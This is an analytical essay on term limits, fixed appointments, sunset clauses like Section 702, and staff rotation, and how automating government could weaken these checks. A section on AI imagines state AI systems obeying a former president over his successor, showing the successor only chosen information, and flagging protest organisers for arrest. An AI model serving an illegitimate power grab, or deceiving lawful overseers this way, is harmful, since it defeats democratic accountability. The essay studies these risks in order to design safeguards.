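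Niger's Constitutional Court also ruled against a president, Mamadou Tandja, in 2009. He replaced the judges and held his referendum anyway, and soldiers overthrew him the following February. More often, courts have helped presidents stay in office, and they played some part in 30% of the successful attempts.

At least two courts besides Colombia's have halted attempts to evade term limits. Versteeg and colleagues describe both cases in their essay, despite claiming that Colombia's court is the only one ever to have done so. Guatemala's constitution bars a president's close relatives from succeeding him, and in 2011 its Supreme Court kept the president's wife out of the election even though the couple had divorced so that she could run. In 2018 the Caribbean Court of Justice, a regional court beyond the Guyanese government's control, restored a limit that a court in Guyana had struck down.

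Cases classed as popular resistance also include opposition from people who weren't protesters. In Burkina Faso in 2014, prominent allies of President Blaise Compaoré left to form their own party, tens of thousands of people demonstrated, and protesters burned the parliament building. The army then forced him to resign. In Malawi, the first proposed amendment fell three votes short of the required two-thirds after eight members of the president's own party campaigned and voted against it. In Zambia, the president could not get his amendment through even though his party held 87% of the legislative seats, according to *Holding the Line*, a review by the American democracy organisation NDI. NDI credits civil society groups with giving legislators the confidence to vote against their leader.

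Protests can fail when soldiers, police officers and legislators stay loyal to the president. In Cameroon in 2008, President Paul Biya used force against riots that his proposed amendment had helped to provoke. Dozens of people died, and the amendment passed. In Burundi in 2015, security forces fired on crowds and the government crushed a brief coup. The evidence suggests that protest stops a president mainly by changing what these groups are willing to do for him.

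The rules for amending a constitution determine how many legislators a president needs to remove his term limit. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) compares joint and split voting on constitutional amendments in countries that democratised in the recent wave. To see why the difference could matter, suppose a lower house has 300 members, an upper house has 100, and amendments need a two-thirds majority. The president controls 230 seats in the lower house and 50 in the upper. If the houses vote together, he has 280 of 400 votes, or 70%, and the amendment passes. If each house must approve it separately, it fails because he has only half the votes in the upper house.

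Such barriers are little use against a president who controls both houses, as Kagame did, and they can also stop a country from restoring term limits it has removed. In Togo, a constitutional amendment needs the approval of four-fifths of the legislature, or two-thirds followed by a referendum. Versteeg and colleagues report that this rule obstructed efforts to bring term limits back.

### The record since 2018

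Grothe and Vaughan find that in at least 36 countries the current head of state has changed the rules on term limits or benefited from such a change. Freedom House rates more than 85% of these countries Not Free and the rest Partly Free. Grothe and Vaughan counted leaders now in office, some of whom changed the rules decades ago, whereas Versteeg and colleagues counted attempts at evasion. The count of leaders can't show whether evasion is becoming more common, although Grothe and Vaughan say it is.

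Several governments have recently abolished or bypassed presidential term limits. In July 2025, El Salvador's legislature, full of President Nayib Bukele's loyalists, abolished them and lengthened presidential terms from five to six years. In October 2025, Chad's military government also abolished term limits and lengthened terms from five to seven years, which could let Mahamat Idriss Déby rule indefinitely. Togo replaced its presidential system with a parliamentary one, and President Faure Gnassingbé moved to a new post with sweeping executive power and no term limit. He therefore does not need a placeholder or a way back to the presidency to stay in power.

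NDI's January 2026 figures for sub-Saharan Africa are similarly poor. Presidents have circumvented or removed term limits in 20 countries, 16 countries have consistently respected them, and seven have not yet faced a serious test. The figure of 20 is approximate because NDI's table lists South Sudan both in that group and among the countries that never had a limit. NDI lists Guinea-Bissau as untested, but Grothe and Vaughan count its president's postponement of an election as evasion.

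Evading a term limit once can make it easier to evade again. Elkins (2021), in *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle*, argues that rewriting a constitution to escape term limits makes it less stable and later leaders less likely to comply. Tajikistan fits this pattern. A peace agreement after its civil war limited the president to a single seven-year term, a referendum in 2003 allowed two, and another in 2016 removed the limit for President Emomali Rahmon.

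Some recent attempts by leaders to extend their time in office failed. Senegal's Constitutional Council blocked President Macky Sall's attempt to postpone the 2024 election, a better result than courts' earlier record would suggest. NDI thinks massive public opposition strengthened the judges' resolve. In Indonesia, powerful figures in the governing coalition kept Joko Widodo from seeking a third term, but the Constitutional Court then created an exception to an age requirement, which let one of his sons run for vice-president.

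### What limits cost

A leader who cannot run again has less reason to please voters. Suppose a president values another term at 100 and could divert public money worth 20 to himself. If doing so would cut his chance of re-election by 30 percentage points, he would expect to lose 30 and gain 20, so he would not take the money. In his last permitted term he cannot be re-elected, so he would take it unless prosecution, his party or concern for his reputation stopped him.

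The size of this effect is hard to measure because second-term presidents have won re-election and have more experience than first-term presidents. A good test would compare leaders with similar records and experience, only some of whom could run again.

The loss should also vary between countries. Re-election disciplines a leader only if voters can learn what he did and can remove him for it. Where he controls the media and the electoral authorities, re-election does little to discipline him, so a limit sacrifices less accountability where entrenchment is most likely. The loss is greater in a healthy democracy, where the limit may also remove someone good at the job. In South Korea, there seems to be general agreement that a single five-year term is too short for effective government. Versteeg and colleagues found several proposals to change that limit, but none that would have let the current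 president stay longer.

Officials can also comply with term limits without much turnover in who holds power. *The Families that Stay Together* (2025), a network analysis of political dynasties in the Philippines, discusses research by Querubin on local officials, who served without limits before 1972. Querubin argues that term limits later strengthened the dynasties, because officials put up relatives to replace them and members of the same family ended up alternating in office. Limits may also have discouraged challengers, perhaps because rivals preferred to wait for an incumbent to leave rather than run against him. Other researchers deny that limits were the main cause of the dynasties' growth, and argue that abolishing them now would strengthen established families' hold on office without producing real competition.

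Limits on legislators carry a different risk. Though meant to spread power, they could strengthen the president and permanent staff at the legislature's expense. A member who has spent twenty years on a budget committee knows which figures an agency tends to leave out, while one who must leave after six years has to rely more on staff or on the executive's own officials. Limits could also make some members more independent, since a party can't threaten to block the re-election of someone who has to leave. *The politics of legislative term limits* (2025), which compares democracies in Latin America and Southeast Asia, describes these reforms as symbolic politics. If that is right, politicians may have adopted them for reasons that had little to do with their effect on the balance of power.

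### Does the limit itself make leaders leave?

Some of the two-thirds of presidents who leave on time would have left even without a term limit, because they want to retire or care about their reputation. The Ibrahim Prize rewards African leaders who, among other things, keep to their constitutional term. American presidents followed a two-term custom from George Washington until Franklin Roosevelt without any legal limit. As of 2020, Versteeg and colleagues knew of no study that had tried to estimate how much a term limit itself increases the chance that a leader leaves on time.

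Comparing countries doesn't isolate the effect of term limits, because countries that keep their limits differ in other ways. They often have stronger parties, freer newspapers and armies that stay out of politics, all of which would help to remove a president even without a limit. NDI, citing the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, says that countries without effective limits account for 90% of Africa's refugees and internally displaced people. But war can drive people from their homes and also help a president suspend the normal rules, so the figure doesn't show whether adopting a limit would reduce displacement.

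Leaders who evade term limits mostly govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free. Some of those countries were unfree before the evasion and others became less free afterwards, so the ratings alone don't show whether evasion reduces freedom. Counting attempts can also understate the effect of term limits, because a president who expects to fail may never try to evade them.

The best evidence that term limits themselves matter comes from presidents' failed attempts to stay past them. In many of these cases, opponents used the constitution to argue that the president had to leave office, and people who disagreed about much else united around that demand. Limits therefore probably do sometimes force leaders out, but these cases don't show how often.

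### What AI could change

Applying these findings to an automated state is inference, because every case above comes from a government staffed by people.

If protest works by making soldiers and police officers reluctant to act, it will work less well when a president needs fewer of them. Suppose clearing a city square takes 5,000 officers and the operation collapses if 500 refuse. If drones and automated surveillance cut the number to 200 operators, the president can choose each of them for loyalty, and a crowd of the same size would threaten him much less. Human police do not always show restraint, as Cameroon and Burundi showed, but a president who depends on thousands of them runs a much greater risk that too many will refuse.

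Knowing when a term expires would help the government as well as its opponents. Police could use AI to identify likely protest organisers in the months before that date and arrest them before anyone gathered. In the protest example, people who heard about the arrests would expect a smaller crowd, so many would stay at home even if the police had detained only a few hundred people.

Presidents might also use better surveillance to learn what people really think. Citizens of authoritarian states often hide their opinions, which is one reason presidents overestimate their support and meet unexpected resistance. With accurate information, an unpopular president could decide not to try to evade his term limit, or could choose a moment when resistance would be weak. Failed attempts would become rarer in either case, so a decline in them would not show that term limits had become safer.

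Legislators stopped amendments to term limits in Zambia and Malawi. Automation does less to weaken this check, because an amendment still needs legislators' votes. If street protest becomes less effective, rules that require a large majority in each house will matter more. A president can still bribe or threaten legislators, and surveillance would give him more material for threats.

Outgoing leaders also face limits on what their staff will do for them. An official who expects to work under the next president has a reason to refuse an illegal order from the current one, since he may have to answer for it later. An AI system has no career to protect. Unless its designers build in some other reason to refuse, a president could get the same obedience from it in his last month as in his first.

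AI could change the placeholder strategy most. The strategy's usual weakness is that the successor, once in office, can turn against the person who chose him. A former president who still controlled the state's AI systems could prevent this. He might keep the passwords needed to change the systems, or have the engineers who maintain them report to him. The new president would sign orders, but the systems might carry out only those his predecessor approved and show him only what his predecessor wanted him to see.

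Control of the state's AI would help a former leader who relies on a placeholder only after the placeholder had won, unless the leader also used it to manipulate the election. In the three failures that Versteeg and colleagues describe in detail, the chosen successor never took office. Kenyan voters rejected Daniel arap Moi's candidate in 2002, Robert Mugabe's party removed him after he chose his wife, and a Guatemalan court kept the president's former wife off the ballot.

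It would make the arrangement harder to spot, however. Versteeg and colleagues count a successor as a placeholder only when people widely regard him as easy to control, for example because he is inexperienced or a close relative. A former leader who controlled the systems could instead choose an experienced politician with a reputation for independence. The handover would look genuine, and opponents would have no obvious violation to unite against.

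A lifetime limit would then lose much of its advantage over a consecutive one, because the former leader would not need to return to office. To work, either kind of limit would have to end his control over the systems on the day he left. The new president could order the engineers to cut off his access, but that would succeed only if they obeyed the new president instead of the old one.

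## Fixed terms for appointed officials and expiry dates for government AI systems

Few of the people left in charge of an automated government would be elected. In an automated tax office, a president or minister would appoint the head of the agency, who would appoint the engineers who can change the AI systems' instructions and the official who approves those instructions. A presidential term limit doesn't cover any of these appointees. The nearest equivalent for them is a fixed term of appointment.

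### A ceiling and a floor

A fixed term can limit how long an official serves and protect the official from early dismissal. This protection usually means that the president may dismiss the official only for cause, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. A legislature can enact either the limit or the protection without the other.

A maximum term can strengthen whoever makes the appointments if officials have no protection from dismissal before it ends. Suppose twelve officials supervise a government's AI systems for six years each, and two of their terms end every year. A president elected for four years will fill eight of the twelve seats without dismissing anyone. Twelve-year terms would cut that to four, but only if the other eight officials were protected from dismissal. Without that protection, she could replace all twelve however long their terms were, and the maximum term would also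 remove officials she would have found awkward to dismiss.

If the president can reappoint officials, anyone who wants a second term has a reason to please her as the first one runs out. A non-renewable term removes that reason, though an official may still hope for another job that the president controls.

An official with a guaranteed minimum term but no maximum is hard to remove, and the longer she stays, the more the agency depends on what only she knows. This resembles the closed circle of survivors that Wu describes.

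### The director of the FBI

The US Congress tried both to limit how long an FBI director could serve and to protect the director from early dismissal. J. Edgar Hoover ran the bureau for nearly 48 years, from May 1924 until his death in May 1972. His tenure had no limit. He also had no real protection from dismissal, because an attorney general had appointed him and the power to appoint an official normally includes the power to dismiss him. *Why Did Congress Set a Ten-Year Term for the FBI Director?* (Kent, Hennessey and Kahn, 2017) describes how he consolidated control of the bureau and accumulated secrets and political favours. An official with no legal protection can therefore still become very hard to remove.

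Congress limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term in 1976, partly in response to a second abuse. L. Patrick Gray, President Nixon's acting director, had briefed the White House daily on the bureau's Watergate investigation and had destroyed relevant documents. Senator Robert Byrd said that a director must not run the bureau as "a political action agency for the President" or turn it into a personal "empire". Congress also considered a four-year term with the option of a second, and two ten-year terms. A single ten-year term would outlast a two-term presidency and give the director no reason to seek reappointment.

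The law limited how long a director could serve, but a minimum tenure was only an expectation. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought it "highly likely" that a legal limit on the president's power to dismiss a director would be unconstitutional, so it relied on the Senate's power to reject a successor. It expected that a president who dismissed a director merely to install his "own man" would have trouble getting that man confirmed.

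Seven directors have served and left under the limit, including Clarence Kelley, whom Nixon appointed in 1973. The Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director Nominations, 1973-2017* (2018) gives the dates of their tenures, except for the end of Christopher Wray's. He left no later than 2025, when his successor took office, according to Fox News' *Kash Patel* (2026).

| Director | Years in post | How the tenure ended |
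|---|---|---|
| Clarence Kelley | 4.6 | Retired |
| William Webster | 9.2 | Left to head the CIA |
| William Sessions | 5.7 | President Clinton dismissed him |
| Louis Freeh | 7.8 | Resigned |
| Robert Mueller | 12.0 | Completed an extended term |
| James Comey | 3.7 | President Trump dismissed him |
| Christopher Wray | 7–8 | Kash Patel succeeded him |

Mueller is the only FBI director to have reached the ten-year limit, and Congress extended it for him. President Obama asked for two more years in May 2011, citing the need for continuity as threats changed. Congress passed a law allowing Mueller one more two-year term, and the Senate confirmed him 100 to 0. The limit has therefore never forced a director out after ten years. It may still have mattered, since no later director has served nearly as long as Hoover, and Obama needed a new law and a new confirmation vote to keep Mueller.

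The FBI director's ten-year term was weaker as a protection against early dismissal. Clinton dismissed William Sessions after a Justice Department investigation found that he had misused the bureau's money, but a rule requiring good cause would probably have allowed that too. Comey's dismissal is the harder case because, as Kent and colleagues point out, Trump admitted that he had the FBI's Russia investigation in mind. The Senate still confirmed Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, by 92 votes to five, 36 days after his nomination.

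That vote might mean that senators never intended to punish an improper dismissal, or that their leverage had instead pushed Trump towards a nominee whom almost all of them could accept. Kent and colleagues had urged the Senate to insist on such a nominee after reports that Trump was considering partisan politicians. Either way, the president could end an inconvenient director's tenure, and the Senate could influence only who came next.

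### Dismissing officials after Trump v. Slaughter

Until recently, Congress could protect some officials from being dismissed without cause before their terms ended. In 1935 the Supreme Court decided in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that Congress could require the president to have cause for dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Dozens of other commissions had similar rules. After returning to office in 2025, Trump dismissed dozens of their members anyway, and several sued.

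On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled for Trump in one of those cases, *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. On this view, an agency exercises executive power when it applies a law to private parties, for example by issuing binding regulations or suing them. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, and the president can probably now dismiss the members of most such commissions without cause.

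The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the central bank's governors, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as narrow. It rested on the administration's failure to let Lisa Cook, a governor Trump had tried to dismiss, argue her case. The vote was five to four. Cook keeps her job only until the lower courts resolve the dispute, according to the news programme Texas Standard. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why agencies that influence monetary policy should be the only ones exempt.

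After *Slaughter*, a commissioner's term still limits how long she can serve, but it no longer protects her from being removed early. This combination favours whoever makes the appointments. An agency whose AI systems choose which companies to investigate would almost certainly be exercising executive power as the Court understands it, so Congress probably couldn't protect the agency's leaders from removal.

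The democratic argument for the majority's view is that voters can punish a president for what his officials do only if he controls them. An official whom nobody can dismiss may also become another Hoover. But a president who replaced the commissioners of an automated agency might control its systems the same day, because there would be few staff left to persuade.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or require more than a simple majority. Suppose a law required the votes of four out of five commissioners to change the instructions of an agency's AI systems. A president could dismiss all five, but the instructions would then stay as they were until the Senate confirmed at least four successors. The law would also have to bar temporary appointees from voting, and it would work only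 if the engineers obeyed it. It would make legitimate changes slower too.

### The people who control government AI

Most of the people who control a government's AI from day to day would rank well below a commissioner. In the tax office, a system administrator might decide who has access to the audit software and whether it keeps a record of changes. A policy official might approve the instructions that determine which returns the software flags, and a purchasing officer might choose its supplier. The supplier's engineers might be able to alter the software without holding any public office.

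*Slaughter* did not settle whether the president can directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may also affect the protection of ordinary civil servants. It is therefore unclear how far American law can protect the administrator or the policy official from dismissal.

A limit on the administrator's term works only if her access ends when her term does. The agency could set her account to expire automatically on that date. Someone else would have to control the expiry dates, or she could extend her own.

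A guaranteed minimum term for an appointed official would have to protect her powers as well as her job. Otherwise, a minister who could not dismiss her could leave her in post on full pay and transfer her access to a more compliant colleague.

A six-year term limit on a purchasing officer would achieve little if she signed a ten-year contract in her last month. The contract's expiry date would then matter more than the end of her term. A contract is also the most practical way to control the supplier's engineers. For instance, it can require the company to hand over access to a competitor when the contract ends.

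### Expiry dates for AI systems

Even if every official leaves on time, a new administrator may inherit her predecessor's AI system unchanged. A sunset clause ends the system's authority unless the legislature renews it.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose sunset clauses on AI decision-making authority, modelled on emergency powers that expire unless renewed. They also want emergency AI systems to end automatically. They worry that a government will introduce something like a contact-tracing app or expanded predictive policing in a crisis and keep it afterwards. They would pair the expiry date with public reporting and an independent board that could withdraw permission early. They list sunset clauses as one of several possible mechanisms, and don't specify how long an authorisation should last or test the idea.

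A sunset clause makes a power expire unless its supporters win a majority to renew it, so the power ends if legislators can't agree. A permanent power stays in force until its opponents get a repeal through the legislature, often against the wishes of a president who uses the power.

### Section 702

The best-documented test of this idea is an American surveillance law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and officials can search the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time.

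Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 and has put a new expiry date on it at every renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). CSIS's *Reforming Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2023), by a Washington think tank, dates the first two renewals to 2013 and 2018. The third, in 2024, passed shortly after the midnight deadline, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On* reports, and lasted only two years. For its first eighteen years, then, Congress always renewed the power in the end. (A temporary predecessor had expired in February 2008, and Congress took five months to replace it.)

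Congress failed to renew Section 702 in 2026. In April, about 20 House Republicans joined most Democrats to block a five-year extension and an 18-month one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026). The House then passed an extension to 2029 by 235 votes to 191, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against considering it, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* A last attempt to pass a short extension failed in the House on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day.

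Objections to warrantless searches were only part of the reason the law expired. Shutt reports in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that negotiations stopped after Trump announced that Bill Pulte would temporarily run the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Democrats said he had no relevant experience and refused to treat the renewal and the appointment as separate issues. The expiry date had given legislators leverage over who would exercise the power, at a time when the courts were making it harder for Congress to protect officials from dismissal.

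### What changed at renewal

Renewals also gave Congress regular chances to rewrite the law. In the 2018 renewal, it required rules for searching the collected messages and limited the FBI's authority to search them. The 2024 law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve most FBI searches for Americans, and the bureau's deputy director to approve most searches for politicians or journalists. It also banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target.

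But the same law expanded the surveillance. It let the agencies collect information about drug trafficking and compel more kinds of companies to help, including many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores messages. When legislators regard a renewal as urgent, anyone who wants to change the law has a convenient opportunity to do so, including people who want more surveillance.

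Supporters of the 2024 law point to 56 changes made in response to criticism, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. It also quotes a sceptic who doubts that anyone knows what good the changes did. Kash Patel, the current FBI director, says that more than 99% of the bureau's searches now comply with the rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a commentary hostile to the programme, says that this figure leaves out some searches. It cites press reports of an unpublished ruling in which a court criticised agencies for using filtering tools to pick out Americans' messages without recording this as a search. If those reports are right, officials got around the rule by using software to do the same thing without calling it a search. A sunset clause for AI would have the same problem if it applied to a named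 product, because an agency could move the same decisions to a different one.

Legislators can also avoid a real decision by attaching the renewal to a bill they feel they have to pass. In November 2026, some senators wanted to add the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill. Reform groups objected that this would deny Congress a separate vote on requiring warrants.

### What happened when the power expired

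The surveillance continued after the law lapsed because the court had approved the procedures for a year in March 2026, and the law allowed existing approvals to remain in force until they expired. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Companies still have to cooperate, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that refusing could cost them $250,000 a day. Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not caused a substantial decline in collection, but he wanted the law renewed before companies began to refuse.

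This makes the 2026 refusal weaker evidence for sunset clauses than it appears. Before any effect was visible, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told Shutt he was confident there would be "no immediate consequences". Legislators who expected the surveillance to continue risked little by letting the law lapse. Congress may worry more about the lapse in March 2027, when the approval runs out.

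An expiry date removes the legal authority for a system but does not switch the system off, so the executive branch may also look for another way to continue using it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes a letter in which two senior senators asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. The Bush administration set a precedent after the attacks of September 2001, when it collected communications outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act on the basis of its own legal theories.

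If Section 702 ends completely, the government can return to the older procedure of asking the court for an order against each target. This is slower and requires more evidence, but the officials and judges needed to do it are still there. An automated agency might have no such fallback. Suppose a benefits office receives 200,000 claims a month and a caseworker can decide 100. The office would need 2,000 caseworkers to manage without AI. If it had kept only 200, ending the system's authority would leave nine out of ten claimants waiting, and hardly any legislator would vote for that.

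The government would then win every renewal, however badly the system behaved. Supporters of Section 702 already make this kind of argument. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that well over half of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing come from it. To keep refusal possible, a benefits office would have to retain and train enough people to do its most urgent work by hand, or keep a second system from another supplier ready to take over. Keeping trained staff would use up some of the savings that led the office to automate. A second system would be cheaper, but if the same few officials controlled both, switching between them would not reduce those officials' power.

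## Moving officials between posts

If the same few officials control both of a benefits office's AI systems, the government can still rotate those officials. For example, the head of audits might run appeals for three years and then move to procurement.

An official who stays in one post for many years can start trading favours with the people she regulates, gather subordinates who owe their careers to her, and become the only person who knows how part of the work is done. A tax inspector who has covered the same streets for fifteen years might take money from shopkeepers to undervalue their property, supervise a clerk he recruited, and be the only one who knows about buildings that appear on no register. If the agency moves him, the shopkeepers have to strike a new deal with a stranger and the clerk gets a new boss. But the agency also loses what he knows about the unregistered buildings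 unless somebody makes him write it down.

Many governments rotate officials mainly to curb bribery. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, describes customs services that move officials between offices at regular intervals. It cites estimates that some developing countries lose 30% or more of their customs revenue to corruption.

### The chance of meeting again

A simple game shows when rotation should stop two people from trading favours. Suppose an inspector and a shopkeeper each do the other a favour whenever they meet. Each favour takes *c* from the giver and gives the receiver a larger benefit, *b*. After each meeting, they will deal with each other again with probability *p*.

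If both keep the bargain, each gains *b* − *c* per meeting. They can expect 1/(1 − *p*) meetings on average, counting the present one, so the arrangement is worth (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *p*) to each of them. Either could instead accept a favour and give nothing back. That is worth *b*, but only once, because the other person will then refuse to cooperate. Keeping the bargain pays if

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *p*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ *c*/*b*.

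If the giver of a favour loses 2 and the receiver gains 3, two people will keep exchanging favours only if the chance of dealing with each other again is at least two-thirds. At exactly two-thirds, they can expect three dealings, so rotation ends the exchange only if it brings the expected number below three.

How often officials need to move therefore depends on how often they deal with the same people. A two-year posting might be short enough for an inspector who sees each shopkeeper once a year. An inspector who sees them every month would have to move after about two months, and no agency could run that way. An agency could instead keep its inspectors in place and assign each case by lot among all the city's inspectors.

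Neither method works well in a small group, because the same people will meet again later. Suppose an official needs one colleague's cooperation each year, and a lottery picks that colleague from *k* candidates. Each year there is a 5% chance that she or this year's partner leaves for good. The probability that the two are ever paired again is (0.95/*k*) ÷ (1 − 0.95(1 − 1/*k*)), which is 16% with 100 candidates, 66% with ten and 79% with five. In a small group, the exchange of favours would therefore survive the rotation.

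That calculation assumes that the two don't mind waiting and that nobody else learns what they do. The exchange would be more fragile if they were impatient, but stronger if others heard how they behaved. If everyone in the group refuses to help a person who has cheated any of them, the exchange depends on the chance of dealing with anyone in the group again, which rotation inside the group doesn't change.

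The officials Wu calls survivors could therefore follow a strict rotation rule and still remain a closed group, with each person's allies now spread across more posts. Rotation can weaken ties between officials only if the group is large or newcomers keep joining.

### Bribery in the laboratory

In 1998, the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in sensitive areas. The effect of rotation is hard to isolate in practice, because corruption is hard to measure before and after a reform and governments often introduce rotation just after a scandal, when officials are being careful anyway. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) therefore tested the idea in a laboratory, with participants who were mostly students.

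Each round paired a "firm" with an "official", although the instructions used neutral language and never mentioned bribery. The firm could offer the official up to nine talers, an invented currency, after paying a fee of two talers. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount offered. She then chose between an honest decision, which gave each of them 36 talers, and a manipulated one, which gave the firm 56 and her 30. Manipulation also cost each of the 16 other participants three talers. With a bribe of six, both members of a corrupt pair finished the round with 48 talers instead of 36. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both would lose all their earnings from the game.

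Abbink randomly paired 54 people anew in each of 30 rounds and compared them with 18 pairs from an earlier experiment who had stayed together. With changing pairs, the average bribe offered was 1.65 talers instead of 2.93, and officials made the manipulated decision in 14.3% of rounds instead of 43.3%. Officials who had received an offer were also less likely to return the favour.

The fixed pairs knew that the game would end after 30 rounds, so purely selfish players would never have bribed anyone. An official has no reason to return a favour in the last round, so a firm has no reason to pay for one, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. People bribed each other anyway, and some did so even with strangers. An agency can therefore use the threshold of *c*/*b* as a guide to the direction of the effect, but not to work out exactly how often to rotate its staff.

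Abbink's result also depends on anonymity. The random pairings came from pools of only three firms and three officials, so the same two people met about ten times on average. They didn't know this and couldn't recognise each other, and bribery fell because they believed they were dealing with strangers. A few dozen senior officials who have worked together for years could not believe this, so the experiment is weak evidence about them. It is more relevant to an agency's dealings with the public, where officials deal with a large number of people.

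Later experiments agree more on how rotation affects officials than on how it affects firms. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that participants in both countries who played officials reciprocated bribes less often when their partners were strangers, and more often kept the money and gave nothing in return. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to reciprocating bribes. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer and so made fewer bad decisions.

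### What turnover costs

None of these experiments includes the disruption or expense of moving officials. A new official has to learn the job, and may do it badly in the meantime. Abbink mentions training costs and the higher salaries an agency may have to pay for staff who can do several jobs, but doesn't model either.

Some of the best evidence of the damage turnover can do comes from Brazil's municipal schools, where mayors have considerable control over staffing and many head teachers are political appointees. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares municipalities where the governing party narrowly lost an election with those where it narrowly won. Chance largely decides such close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

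In Brazilian municipalities where a new party took office, test scores a year after the election were lower by roughly 0.08 standard deviations for fourth-graders and 0.05 for eighth-graders, according to the American Economic Association's *Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (2022). In a 2018 draft of the article, Akhtari and colleagues estimated that a change of party raised the replacement rate by 28 percentage points for head teachers and 11 for other teachers. They put the loss in test scores at about a third of the gain from some of the most successful education reforms, such as smaller classes.

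Staff turnover is the most likely cause. Scores didn't fall in schools outside the municipality's control, which rules out a local recession or a rise in crime. The 2018 draft also found no fall in overall municipal spending, and the effect was similar whether the winners were on the left or the right. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with only minor differences in computation.

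A planned rotation should do less harm than this, because it could exchange one experienced head teacher for another. In Brazil, the new heads had less experience of running a school and the new teachers had less education. But these differences didn't fully explain the fall in scores. Staff in the affected schools also reported less training, fewer meetings and weaker collaboration, and exchanging experienced people could still cause problems like these.

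Governments sometimes exempt from rotation the jobs in which inexperience is most dangerous. Ancient Athens filled most of its offices for a year at a time but allowed voters to re-elect generals without limit. A city at war had good reason to keep a general who won battles, but the exemption also allowed Pericles to build the kind of lasting influence that short terms denied to other officials. An automated agency would be tempted to exempt whoever understands its AI systems best, even though that is the person it is most important to rotate.

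### Transfers as a ruler's weapon

Moving officials can help rulers protect their own power. A governor who spends ten years in one province gets to know its garrison commander, merchants and judges. They might help him take bribes, but they might also help him refuse an order or challenge the ruler. Moving him every two years gives him too little time to build that much support.

Honest officials need lasting relationships too. Suppose two officials promise to support each other if either refuses an unlawful order. Keeping the promise would harm the supporter, but by less than it would help the colleague. Each can rely on the promise only if they expect to keep working together. An exchange of bribes depends on the same expectation, so rotation fast enough to break up corrupt pairs will break up these pairs as well.

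Qing China barred officials from serving in their home province. This kept a magistrate away from relatives who would expect favours, and also from friends who might have taken his side against the court. As a stranger, he would have depended on the court for his authority and on local clerks for his knowledge of the district.

India provides detailed evidence of politicians using transfers to control officials. Its senior administrators belong to the Indian Administrative Service, a corps of fewer than 5,000 people in 2005. State politicians can't hire, dismiss or demote them, or change their pay, but a state's chief minister can have them moved. In *Traveling Agents*, Iyer and Mani (2012) followed the careers of 2,802 of these officers between 1980 and 2004. An officer had a 53% chance of being moved in any given year. The average posting lasted 16 months, although official bodies recommended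 three to five years.

A transfer can punish an officer without formally demoting them. Most officers would see a move from the finance department to the department of youth affairs as a demotion, even on the same pay. About two-fifths of transfers were between an important post and an unimportant one, in either direction.

When a new chief minister took office, the chance of a transfer rose by about five percentage points, with most of the extra moves in the first four months. The increase was 7.6 points if a new party had come to power and 3.7 if the same party had only changed its leader. These increases are small compared with the 53% baseline, so most transfers would have happened without a change of chief minister, and the study could not measure how many of those were political. Frequent transfers also predate Indian democracy. Iyer and Mani cite research showing that two-thirds of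 district officers in 1936, under British rule, had been in their posts for less than a year.

Career patterns are better evidence of political control. Officers who ranked near the top of their intake faced fewer political transfers, but over their careers they were no more likely to hold important posts. In Uttar Pradesh, where parties appealed to voters by caste, officers were more likely to get important posts if they shared the caste of the chief minister's main supporters. Iyer and Mani conclude that officers can succeed through loyalty instead of skill, so some junior officers have less reason to become good at the work. If postings in an automated government followed the same pattern, ambitious officials would have less reason to learn how to check its AI systems.

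Road construction and immunisation rates did not differ systematically between Indian districts with high and low transfer rates. This may mean that India's senior generalists are easier to replace than Brazil's head teachers, or that districts with many transfers differ in other ways that hide the damage.

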